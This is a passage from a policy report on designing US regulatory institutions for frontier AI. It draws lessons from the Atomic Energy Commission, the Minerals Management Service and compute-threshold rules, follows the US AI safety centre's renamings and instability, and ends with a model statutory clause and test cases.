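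*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, went further. It proposed moving the government's AI Safety Institute out of the Commerce Department and making it an independent regulator, run by commissioners from both parties with staggered terms. Developers would need a licence for training runs above 10²⁵ operations. Separate licences would cover large data centres and companies that build applications on licensed models. A board of experts could order a dangerous model shut down. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, however, the President could probably dismiss the commissioners at will, so the balance between parties would protect the agency less than ControlAI intended.

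Naming one agency still leaves open where to put it. The Special Competitive Studies Project's *AI Governance Authority Options Memo* (2023), from a think tank founded by former Google chief Eric Schmidt, compares three locations.

| Location | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| New standalone agency | Expertise and institutional memory stay together, and AI doesn't compete with older duties | Highest set-up cost, and work may drift away from regulators who know each industry |
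| Office in an existing department | Cheaper and faster to set up, with the host's powers available | The host may bend the office to its own priorities |
| White House unit | Neutral ground for coordinating agencies | It cannot regulate |

The memo also compares three ways to staff the agency. Permanent employees have the fewest conflicts of interest, but they cost the most and can lose touch with a fast-moving industry. Fellows on short postings bring current knowledge, but they may return to a company after seeing its competitor's secrets. Part-time contractors cost the least, but there may be too few of them to review complicated systems properly.

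### Would it regulate the whole economy?

Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, of the R Street Institute, opposed a new AI agency in a 2023 essay for the Federalist Society, a conservative and libertarian legal group. They argued that a legislature should create an agency only to gather expertise that exists nowhere else. In their view, some technical knowledge applies to all uses of AI, but the people who can judge whether AI is safe in a lorry or a hospital already work for the agencies that oversee transport and medicine. An AI agency, they argued, would have to duplicate all of that expertise and would become an "economy-wide regulator" that made policy in place of Congress.

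They also predicted capture, in which a regulator serves the industry instead of the public. The leading developers would help write the first rules and gain from any that raised their rivals' costs.

These two objections are hard to apply to the same agency. Chilson and Thierer think regulators of a single industry are most at risk of capture. An agency that regulated the whole economy would face pressure from banks, carmakers and hospitals as well as AI developers, and those industries often want different things. An agency that supervised only frontier developers would avoid the first objection but be more exposed to the second.

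Drafters can limit an agency's remit to those companies. The FRONTIER bill in the U.S. House of Representatives places most of its duties on developers that have trained a frontier model, earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. A hospital that uses a chatbot has none of these duties. The tests also exclude some companies that a safety agency would want to watch. A start-up that had spent $5 billion on training but had no revenue would escape most of the bill's duties.

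ControlAI's proposed licence for applications would widen the remit again. Anyone building on a licensed model, possibly thousands of companies, would have to declare what the product was for and which sectors would use it. Under the plan, products that closely resembled licensed ones would get automatic approval. Even so, Chilson and Thierer's first objection is still strong against this part of the plan, though it is weak against a licence for training the largest models.

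A narrower remit doesn't resolve the concern about regulatory capture. Five or ten companies can easily agree on what they want from a regulator, and they employ most of the people it would like to hire. ControlAI also proposes funding the agency through fees from those companies. The Special Competitive Studies Project warned that an agency dependent on fees might start catering to the firms that pay it, as the Office of Thrift Supervision had reason to do before 2008.

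### One agency, two missions

In 1954 Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both to encourage a private nuclear power industry and to protect the public from its reactors. By the early 1970s the AEC had a budget of more than $2 billion a year and employed or funded many of the country's leading nuclear scientists.

The AEC's regulators nevertheless depended on its promoters. The division that developed new reactors also controlled safety research, and its director, Milton Shaw, put a new type of reactor ahead of studies the regulators wanted. In public hearings that began in 1972, scientists from the AEC's laboratories questioned its claims about emergency cooling systems. The AEC had also chosen in 1965 not to publish an updated accident study with worse results than its 1957 study, and released the papers only in 1973, under pressure from critics.

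In 1974 Congress abolished the AEC, partly because of this conflict and partly because the oil crisis had created demand for a broader energy research agency. It gave reactor licensing to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and moved research and promotion elsewhere.

The split did not quickly change how the regulators worked. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, a presidential commission led by the mathematician John Kemeny found that the old promotional attitude still influenced the NRC. It also found that the NRC had missed a warning. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and operators wrongly cut back the emergency cooling, much as operators did at Three Mile Island 18 months later. An NRC inspector, James Creswell, pressed his superiors about Davis-Besse and reached two of the commissioners only days before the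 1979 accident. The NRC had the record in one place, as supporters of a single agency recommend, but did not warn other plants in time.

Separation did make the NRC easier to judge. Kemeny's commission could measure it against one goal, safety, and its leaders could not reply that Congress had also told them to build up the industry. Congress partly retreated from that single goal in the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which told the NRC to revise its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power.

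Offshore oil produced a similar conflict. Interior Secretary James Watt created the Minerals Management Service (MMS) by departmental order in 1982. The agency leased the seabed to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year from them and policed safety on their rigs. In April 2010, a blowout on the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers and started the largest offshore oil spill in US history.

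The national commission that investigated the spill reported in 2011 that MMS had long put revenue ahead of safety. The agency had also fallen behind the technology, and none of its rules required the pressure test that the rig's crew misread on the night of the blowout. The Interior Department's inspector general found more direct evidence of capture in the agency's office in Lake Charles, Louisiana. Inspectors there had accepted gifts from oil companies, and one had inspected a company's platforms four times while negotiating a job with it.

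MMS was also short of inspectors. An Interior Department review in September 2010 counted about 55 inspectors for some 3,000 facilities in the Gulf, or one for every 54. Along the Pacific coast, five inspectors covered 23 facilities. Even honest inspectors with no interest in revenue would have struggled to cover so many facilities in the Gulf.

Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the break-up of MMS 29 days after the blowout, and by October 2011 three separate bodies handled leasing, safety and revenue. Fixing the safety work took much longer. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that the new safety bureau still used investigation policies from before the spill and had made limited progress on old weaknesses in enforcement. Salazar's order was enough to separate the missions, but it did not give the safety bureau the skills it lacked.

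A milder version of this conflict appears in H.R. 9363, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives that would put the government's AI testing centre into law. It would direct the centre both to measure AI risks and to support continued US leadership in AI. The centre would have no power to approve models, so it could not approve a dangerous one to help the industry. But its director would decide whether to publish each evaluation, and the two purposes would conflict if a leading American model did badly.

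### A remit tied to a number

Even an agency with one clear mission may have a remit that no longer fits the technology. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that when drafters want to control something hard to define, such as dangerous computers, they write the rule around a proxy that officials can measure. Once the proxy stops tracking the danger, the rule covers too little or too much.

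In 1991 US export controls defined a supercomputer as any machine capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers soon became that fast, and the limit kept US companies from selling them abroad. Officials raised it to 1,500 million in 1994, 7,000 million in 1996 and 12,300 million in 1999, then three times in 2000, ending at 85,000 million, about 436 times the original figure. By then anyone could link cheap, uncontrolled computers into a cluster that outperformed most supercomputers, but the government kept this measure until 2006. It was always clear who ran the controls, but that did not make the number a better measure of danger.

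Congress made a different mistake in the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which put royalties on digital recorders. Congress expected digital tape to become standard and excluded recordings stored on computer hard drives. When record companies sued the maker of an early MP3 player, a federal appeals court held that the Act did not cover the device because it copied music from a hard drive. The court accepted that its ruling would "effectively eviscerate the Act".

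A threshold of 10²⁶ operations of training compute can also miss dangerous models, as better algorithms reduce the compute they need, and cover ordinary ones, as computing gets cheaper. In the second case, the agency's remit grows without anyone deciding to extend it.

*The Governance Misspecification Problem* recommends stating a rule's purpose in its text, reviewing the rule regularly and updating it quickly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) likewise recommends that any compute threshold come with a way to change it. The FRONTIER bill follows much of this advice. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security must review the thresholds at least every two years and publish the result. Each threshold should be set at the level that best captures the models and developers that pose a catastrophic risk, taking better algorithms into account.

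But the bill lets the Under Secretary only "increase" a threshold. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations to produce when the bill becomes law, and better algorithms halve that figure every year. After two years, a developer needs only 5 × 10²⁵ operations. The Under Secretary's first review would show that the threshold was at least twice as high as it should be, but only Congress could lower it.

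Other legislators have chosen different updating rules. According to the Center for Data Innovation, the European Commission can amend the AI Act's thresholds through secondary legislation, and the Act mentions more efficient algorithms and hardware. California's SB 53 requires only an annual reassessment. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a bill reproduced by ETO AGORA, would have had the Secretary of Commerce recommend changes to Congress every two years.

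The one-way rule sensibly stops an official from extending the agency's power to smaller companies, which critics of an economy-wide regulator fear most. But it also means the agency can correct the threshold only when it covers too much, and covering too little is the more dangerous error in a law about catastrophes.

A lower threshold would solve only part of the problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan pointed out in a 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper that capabilities increasingly come from the software around a model and the computing power used to run it, neither of which a training threshold counts. H.R. 9363 avoids this problem by letting the centre's director define the systems it covers by their characteristics and capabilities, and update the definition as needed. Congress can easily allow that flexibility because the centre has no power over companies.

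### The institute that kept changing its name

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that develops measurement methods and technical standards. No statute created it. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to their models for testing before and after release.

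That year, committees approved the Future of AI Innovation Act in the Senate and the AI Advancement and Reliability Act in the House, either of which would have given the institute a legal basis. Both bills lapsed in January 2025 without becoming law. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left the next month.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained that national security had served as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre kept testing models but focused on national security risks, and it took on the job of resisting foreign rules that burdened American companies.

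Its leadership became unstable in 2026. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), the government hired a new director in April and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Bennet (2026) reports in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. The centre also stopped publishing its evaluations, and in August members of Congress began to ask why.

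In an executive order in late September, President Trump told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications and other non-statutory documents, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. The centre then changed its name for the second time, from CAISI to CAISSI. If Congress had set the name in statute, the order would not have changed it.

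Control of the centre was also moving. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported on 12 October, citing The Information, that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, who runs its science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official blamed the move on coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

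Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, had meanwhile become head of the new Super Intelligence Force and was responsible for coordinating the government's dealings with AI companies (WBOI, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*, 2026). A senator who wanted to know why the centre had stopped publishing could therefore have questioned Lutnick, Raman, Kratsios, Cairncross or Clayton. The problem of many hands, which usually counts against sharing powers among several agencies, arose here within one small centre.

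Some observers told the Associated Press that a closer link to the President could bring the centre more influence and money. It might, since officials tend to respond to the White House. Critics fear that political staff will soften or bury findings that embarrass the industry. Outsiders can't easily check either prediction while the centre publishes nothing.

Congress is again trying to put the centre into law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House Science Committee approved H.R. 9363 unanimously in June. The bill would establish the centre within NIST under another new name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation, so a Secretary could not legally abolish or move it. But the bill would not have prevented most of the trouble in 2026, because a Secretary could still fire the director and the director could still withhold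 evaluations. The section would expire after five years.

The bill also says that when a developer gives the centre information, no level of government may use it to regulate the developer's related activities. This should encourage companies to volunteer for tests, but it could cause problems if Congress also passed the FRONTIER Act. If a voluntary test showed that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the developer could argue that the Secretary of Commerce may not use the result to justify an emergency order, even though the Secretary's own department ran the test.

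### How long agencies last

The institute's troubles would be less worrying if government bodies usually survived such periods, and in 1976 the political scientist Herbert Kaufman published evidence that they do. He found that 148 of 175 US government organisations that existed in 1923, or about 85%, still existed in 1973.

David Lewis, another political scientist, challenged this view in *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002). Kaufman's method missed every agency created and abolished between his two dates. Lewis instead followed the federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997, and estimated the risk each year that the government would abolish a surviving agency. He found that 62% of them had gone by 1997. Changes in political control were a major cause, with the risk rising when an agency's opponents took office.

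Lewis's figure overstates how often governments abandon a task, because another body may take over the work, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did from the Atomic Energy Commission. It can also understate political damage to agencies that survive. For example, the AI Safety Institute lost its name, its director and part of its purpose after the change of president in 2025.

In later work Lewis found that agencies with more protection from presidential control lasted longer. After *Slaughter*, Congress can't give an AI regulator with real powers nearly as much of that protection. A statute still helps, because a president who closes an agency that Congress created risks losing in court, but it doesn't guarantee survival. Congress made the US Agency for International Development a separate agency by statute in 1998, and the Trump administration dismantled it in 2025 without a new law.

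### What a larger budget would fix

The AI centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, according to ABC News. H.R. 9363 would authorise $20 million. Representative Obernolte, its sponsor, called that "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure, Roll Call reported.

He also withdrew a proposal to remove a limit on hiring. The bill lets the Secretary pay technical experts up to a ceiling tied to the vice president's salary, but allows no more than 15 appointments "under this subsection". The sponsors presumably meant the limit to apply only to these experts. But the same subsection covers the hiring of ordinary staff, so a strict reader could apply the limit to everyone, which would leave the centre with about half the 30 people it has had.

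More money would let the centre hire engineers and test more models, and might persuade some of those engineers to stay. MMS also needed money for staff, since its Gulf inspectors each had dozens of facilities to cover. But money would not have settled whether MMS put safety or revenue first, and the AEC suppressed bad news despite its large budget. A larger budget also would not give CAISSI a clearer line of command or give the Under Secretary the power to lower a threshold.

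Drafters can name an agency and still avoid conflicting missions or a badly chosen threshold by choosing a narrower mission or a better measure. The risk of political control is more closely tied to naming a single agency. When one agency has all the expertise, a president who wants to silence it has to replace only one director. If the NSA and the Energy Department's laboratories also tested models and could publish their results, silencing CAISSI would achieve much less.

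Underfunding also weakens the main advantage of having one agency, which is that somebody has to answer for a failure. A director with 30 staff can fairly tell the committee members who voted on the budget that the agency could not test every model. The July FRONTIER bill would give the Under Secretary the same excuse from the first day, because it authorises no money for the office.

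## Designs that combine a defined task with a named agency

A statute can both name an agency and define its task, but if it fixes both permanently, Congress will need to pass a new law whenever either stops working. Drafters can avoid this in several ways. The right ones depend on the task, because an arrangement that works for collecting reports may work badly for imposing fines.

### Three choices for each task

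Camacho and Glicksman (2014), in *Functional Government in 3-D*, advise legislators to make three choices separately for each "function", their word for a kind of work such as monitoring, issuing permits or enforcement. The choices are whether to centralise the work in one body or spread it among many, whether to let the bodies' powers overlap or keep them distinct, and whether to make the bodies coordinate or let them act independently.

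Governments often confuse merging agencies with reducing overlap or improving coordination. In 2012 President Obama proposed merging six business and trade agencies into one department to achieve both. Camacho and Glicksman point out that a merger doesn't necessarily do either. The new department would have had one division for small business and another for statistics, and both could have claimed the job of compiling small-business statistics. Congress could instead have kept all six agencies and either redrawn their remits to remove the overlap or required them to share information.

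The best design can differ even between closely related tasks. Camacho and Glicksman read the USA PATRIOT Act, passed after the attacks of September 2001, as requiring security agencies to share information but letting each analyse it independently. Sharing kept the agencies from collecting the same facts twice, and separate analysis made groupthink less likely. Developers could similarly file each AI incident report once, and several agencies could interpret it independently.

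Camacho and Glicksman generally favour spreading out permits and enforcement, because local officials know local conditions. That reason is weak for frontier AI because a developer sells the same model in every state, unlike pollution from a factory, which may be local. There are also too few AI engineers to staff fifty testing offices. The EU moved towards centralisation for similar reasons when it gave its AI Office tasks that national authorities would otherwise have had. The table shows the three choices applied to frontier AI, allowing for this difference.

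| Power | How centralised | How overlapping | How coordinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | One federal office receives all reports | Several agencies may analyse them and run their own tests | The office must share reports, but each agency reaches its own view |
| Licensing | One federal body decides | None | The body must consult weapons and cyber specialists |
| Halting | One federal official, with a named substitute | Only if the first official doesn't respond | The official consults before the order, or just after it in an emergency |
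| Penalising | Federal and state attorneys general | Any of them may sue | Each decides alone, but courts hear one case at a time about a violation |

Halting is the hardest task to assign. Under the FRONTIER Act, only the Secretary of Commerce can use the emergency power, so nobody else can act if the Secretary ignores a warning. But letting a substitute overrule the Secretary would create a second regulator. One compromise is to let the substitute act only if the Secretary doesn't answer a written warning within, say, 48 hours. A Secretary who considered the warning and refused in writing would keep control, and Congress would have the reasons for refusing.

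Overlap is safer for penalties, because a court reviews each penalty before the developer pays. It can also help with writing standards, as in US car emissions law. The Clean Air Act generally stops states from setting their own standards for new cars, but California may set stricter ones if the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) grants a waiver, and other states may adopt California's standards. The first Trump administration revoked California's authority over cars' greenhouse gases in 2019, arguing that a second set of standards raised costs.

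In *How to Improve Allocations of Regulatory Authority* (The Regulatory Review, 2019), Camacho and Glicksman argued that having both federal and California emissions rules had not been a problem for carmakers so far, and that the overlap protected the public if federal rules were too weak. They accepted that people with other priorities might disagree. Congress could use a similar waiver to let states keep stricter AI laws. But California's authority was withdrawn before the Biden administration restored it in 2022, so a waiver for AI laws would probably depend partly on who is president.

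### The devices and what they cost

A statute can let someone decide later who will perform a task and name a default agency to do it until then. Under the Clean Air Act, states write plans for meeting national air quality standards, and the EPA can write one for a state that fails to submit an acceptable plan. The EU's AI Act names no default national supervisor, so some countries still had no supervisor more than a year after the deadline for choosing one. A default agency prevents such delays from leaving a task undone, but it has to keep staff ready for work it may never receive. A government that finds the default convenient may also never look for a better agency.

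A successor clause names who takes over if the named agency ceases to exist. It should also transfer that agency's rules, licences, records, money and open cases. Otherwise a developer could argue that an investigation ended when the agency did. Drafters must guess, perhaps decades ahead, which other body will be fit for the work.

Conditions of competence and independence reduce the risk of a bad guess. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017), by the Government Accountability Office, lists five elements of good oversight where accidents are rare but can do great damage:

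- The overseer is structurally separate from the bodies it oversees.
- It has the access and working knowledge to check compliance.
- It has enough expert staff.
- It gives key information to the people most affected.
- It has clear authority to compel compliance.

A legislature could require any agency that holds an AI power to meet these conditions. But if the agency loses the power whenever it fails to meet them, a developer could contest an order by claiming that the agency had two fewer engineers than required. If failure leads only to a critical report, a weak agency can keep the power for years.

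Another design names a lead agency and requires it to consult others. Freeman and Rossi's *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012) describes weak and strong versions of this duty. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, an interagency committee recommends substances for the EPA to regulate, and the EPA must act on the advice or publish its reasons for not doing so. In a stronger version, the Interior Department can't issue rules on the disposal of coal-mining waste until the EPA agrees. Such a veto might suit the rules for AI licences, which officials write over months, but it could be disastrous for an emergency order.

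Appointing a lead agency doesn't guarantee that the others will follow it. In 2005 Congress told the Energy Department to coordinate federal permits for electricity transmission lines. Nine agencies signed an agreement in 2006, but companies still had to apply to one agency after another. In 2009 the agencies signed a new agreement with deadlines and a single shared record. It also moved the lead role for projects on federal land to the departments that managed most of that land.

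Federal agencies most often coordinate by signing agreements with each other, according to Freeman and Rossi. These agreements are often under ten pages long, and agencies can sign them without waiting for Congress. A 2005 agreement, for example, lets the federal energy regulator request trading data from the futures regulator and specifies who may see it. AI agencies could share incident reports on similar terms. But courts generally can't enforce these agreements, no central database collects them, and an agency that objects to one can block it by refusing to cooperate.

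A joint rule is usually more visible and easier to enforce, because two or more agencies adopt the same legally binding text. It takes longer to write, since each agency must accept every line. If Commerce and the NSA had to agree on a joint rule for testing models, either could delay it indefinitely.

Shah (2018) warns in *Congress's Agency Coordination* that coordination duties written into statute may make it less clear who is accountable within the executive branch. If the NSA advised against releasing a model, Commerce allowed it, and harm followed, each agency could blame the other. Requiring the NSA to advise in writing and Commerce to answer in writing, each by a deadline, would at least create a record of who knew what, and when.

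Finally, a statute can let the executive move a task by order, subject to a legislative vote. In Britain, the government can usually move functions from one minister to another by an order that either House of Parliament may annul. The United States once had a similar system. President Nixon created the EPA in 1970 through a reorganisation plan that either chamber of Congress could have rejected within 60 days.

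In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down vetoes by a single chamber, because Congress must make law through both chambers and present it to the President. Camacho and Glicksman note that the Court put accountable government ahead of efficiency. Congress can still promise a quick vote on a President's plan, but both chambers must pass the plan as a law. Obama asked for such a system in 2012, but the bills to create it never reached a vote.

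### A treaty that leaves the choice to governments

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, requires each member state to "designate or establish" a national authority as the contact point for other members and for the organisation that carries out the treaty's inspections. Each government must tell the organisation which body it has chosen.

Governments have used this freedom in different ways. Congress told the President to designate the State Department and required it to work with a group of other departments. The Commerce Department handles much of the contact with chemical companies. Britain has moved the task between departments several times in government reorganisations, most recently to its energy department, and the treaty did not need to change.

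The duty to notify lets foreign officials know whom to contact, but it doesn't ensure that the contact has much power. The treaty separately requires members to make its prohibitions criminal offences in their own law. In 2003 the members adopted an action plan because some had still not named an authority and many had not passed all the necessary laws. A treaty on AI incidents could create national contact points just as easily, but they would have little to report if they couldn't demand information from developers.

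### Two departments with matching rules

The Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates US laboratory work on dangerous pathogens, divides that task between two named agencies. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), part of the health department, covers pathogens that threaten people, such as the Ebola virus. The Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), part of the agriculture department, covers those that threaten animals or plants, such as the foot-and-mouth disease virus. Both agencies regulate anthrax, under parallel rules, because it threatens both people and animals.

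A laboratory that wants to study an agent that both agencies regulate can apply to either one, which avoids much of the usual confusion. In December 2016 the programme covered 276 laboratories, of which 238 had registered with the CDC.

A harder problem is that both agencies have laboratories of their own. They agreed in 2012 that APHIS would lead inspections of CDC laboratories, and in March 2015 that the CDC would lead inspections of all agriculture department laboratories. GAO found that APHIS led at least three inspections of its own department's laboratories later that year. APHIS officials said they had overlooked the change. CDC inspectors also still took part in inspections of CDC laboratories, because they knew more about human diseases.

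GAO therefore concluded that the programme was not structurally independent of every laboratory it oversaw. That conclusion holds whether or not any inspector was lenient. The structure also had an advantage: inspectors could ask their own agency's scientists about unfamiliar equipment. Great Britain gives the work to a separate health and safety regulator, which avoids the conflict of interest but must find that expertise elsewhere.

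The original agreement failed because nobody was responsible for checking that inspectors followed it. In December 2017, the agencies adopted a joint procedure. They narrowed the original commitment so that the CDC leads only at laboratories APHIS owns, and had the two directors meet every two weeks to check who would lead each inspection. GAO later recorded all 11 of its recommendations as implemented.

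AI legislation could create the same conflict if an agency that tested companies' models also built its own. The FRONTIER bill in the U.S. House of Representatives mostly avoids the question because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government." Under a law that covered government models, agencies would need to inspect each other's work, and someone would need to check that they did.

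### Capacity now, regulation later

All these devices assume that an existing body can do the work. Bullock (2026) describes a strategy that he and Christoph Winter, both of the Institute for Law & AI, call "radical optionality". They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now but build the capacity to regulate far more advanced AI if it arrives. Nobody knows when that might happen or how dangerous the systems would be. Bullock argues that even a small chance justifies preparing, because some precautions hinder innovation very little.

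His list begins with reporting duties, transparency rules and protection for whistleblowers. He would also make it easier for agencies to hire technical experts and share information securely. He wants Congress to avoid overriding state laws too early or too broadly, because doing so would remove options that might later prove useful.

Libertarians may object that a government with a new power will start to see reasons to use it. Bullock admits that he can't rule out abuse, but replies that if a public backlash leads to demands for regulation, developers may prefer officials who know enough to write narrow rules.

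An agency's technical capacity may also go unused if it has no power to act. The UK's AI Security Institute, which Bullock praises, and the US Commerce Department's AI centre can both test models, but neither can stop a release. Skilled people may leave if nobody has to act on their findings. This objection applies less to Bullock's proposed reporting duties, which would give officials a power they could use immediately.

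Congress could answer both objections with a dormant power. It would pass a law now giving a named agency the power to halt a model, which would take effect only after a specified finding, such as a test showing that some model gives serious help with a biological weapon. Engineers would know that their test results could bring the power into effect. But officials who opposed regulation could avoid running the test, so more than one body should be able to make the finding.

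### A rewritten clause and three tests

The July FRONTIER bill names its main official in a definition, with no substitute if the post is empty. An invented replacement could read:

> (a) The responsible officer shall receive and investigate incident reports, license independent verification organisations and review the thresholds in this Act.
>
> (b) The responsible officer is the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. If that post has been vacant for more than 30 days or no longer exists, the Secretary of Commerce is the responsible officer. If the Department of Commerce no longer exists, the Secretary of Energy is the responsible officer. Rules, licences, records, funds and open cases pass to each new officer.
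>
> (c) The responsible officer shall employ enough qualified staff for these tasks and hold no financial interest in a developer. The Government Accountability Office shall report to Congress each year on whether the officer meets these conditions. Failure to meet them does not invalidate the officer's decisions.
>
> (d) The responsible officer leads every federal civil investigation of an incident. The officer shall send each incident report to the National Security Agency and the Department of Energy within 24 hours, and answer their written advice with reasons within 14 days. Other federal civil investigations of the incident pause until the officer decides the case or 30 days have passed since the report. Developers shall preserve all records during the pause.
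>
> (e) The President may propose moving any of these tasks to another Senate-confirmed official. The move takes effect only if Congress approves it by joint resolution. Each chamber shall vote within 60 days.
>
> (f) If the responsible officer finds in writing that a model below a threshold poses a danger that would be a catastrophic risk in a frontier model, this Act applies to that model and its developer for 180 days. The officer may renew the finding on new evidence. The officer may demand the information needed to make the finding from any developer reasonably suspected of having such a model.

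#### The agency is abolished

If Congress abolished the Under Secretary's post in a spending law that didn't mention AI, incident reports under the July text would still be due to an official who no longer existed. Under the rewritten clause, the Secretary of Commerce would take over the same day, and existing licences would stay valid.

The clause also applies if the Secretary leaves the post empty. After 30 days the Secretary must do the work personally, which gives the Secretary a good reason to appoint someone. But the clause can't stop the engineers from leaving. A Secretary with no staff would miss deadlines, although Congress would still know whom to question.

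#### Two agencies claim the case

In a hypothetical case, an AI agent breaks into a bank's computers and the developer reports it on 1 March. The Under Secretary opens an investigation, and so does the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which suspects that the developer misled customers about its security. The clause makes the Under Secretary the lead, so the FTC must pause its investigation, but it can resume on 31 March at the latest. The FBI does not have to pause, because the clause covers only civil cases. The NSA and the Energy Department have the report by 2 March, and if the NSA sends advice on 10 March, the Under Secretary must answer by 24 March.

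The pause resembles the July bill's rule for state lawsuits, except that the FTC can continue even if the Under Secretary closes the case on terms generous to the developer. The developer may face two investigations, one after the other, and the FTC loses up to a month while witnesses' memories fade. The agencies could also disagree about whether they are investigating the same incident, and a court might have to decide.

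#### A dangerous model falls below the threshold

Finally, suppose a developer uses better algorithms to train a model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, half the bill's threshold, and the model can help someone make a biological weapon. Under the July bill, thresholds can be raised but not lowered, so the Act would not cover the model. Paragraph (f) lets the Under Secretary bring that one model under the Act within days. The Secretary of Commerce could then issue an emergency order against it, if the risk met the bill's test.

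The written finding, the 180-day limit and the need for new evidence at each renewal make it difficult for the Under Secretary to use this power to regulate the whole industry, as small developers might fear. The greater weakness is that the Under Secretary must first suspect the model. Its developer has no duty to report anything while the model stays below the threshold, so a warning would probably have to come from an employee, a victim or another agency's tests. Even a prompt order would do little if the developer had already published the model's weights.
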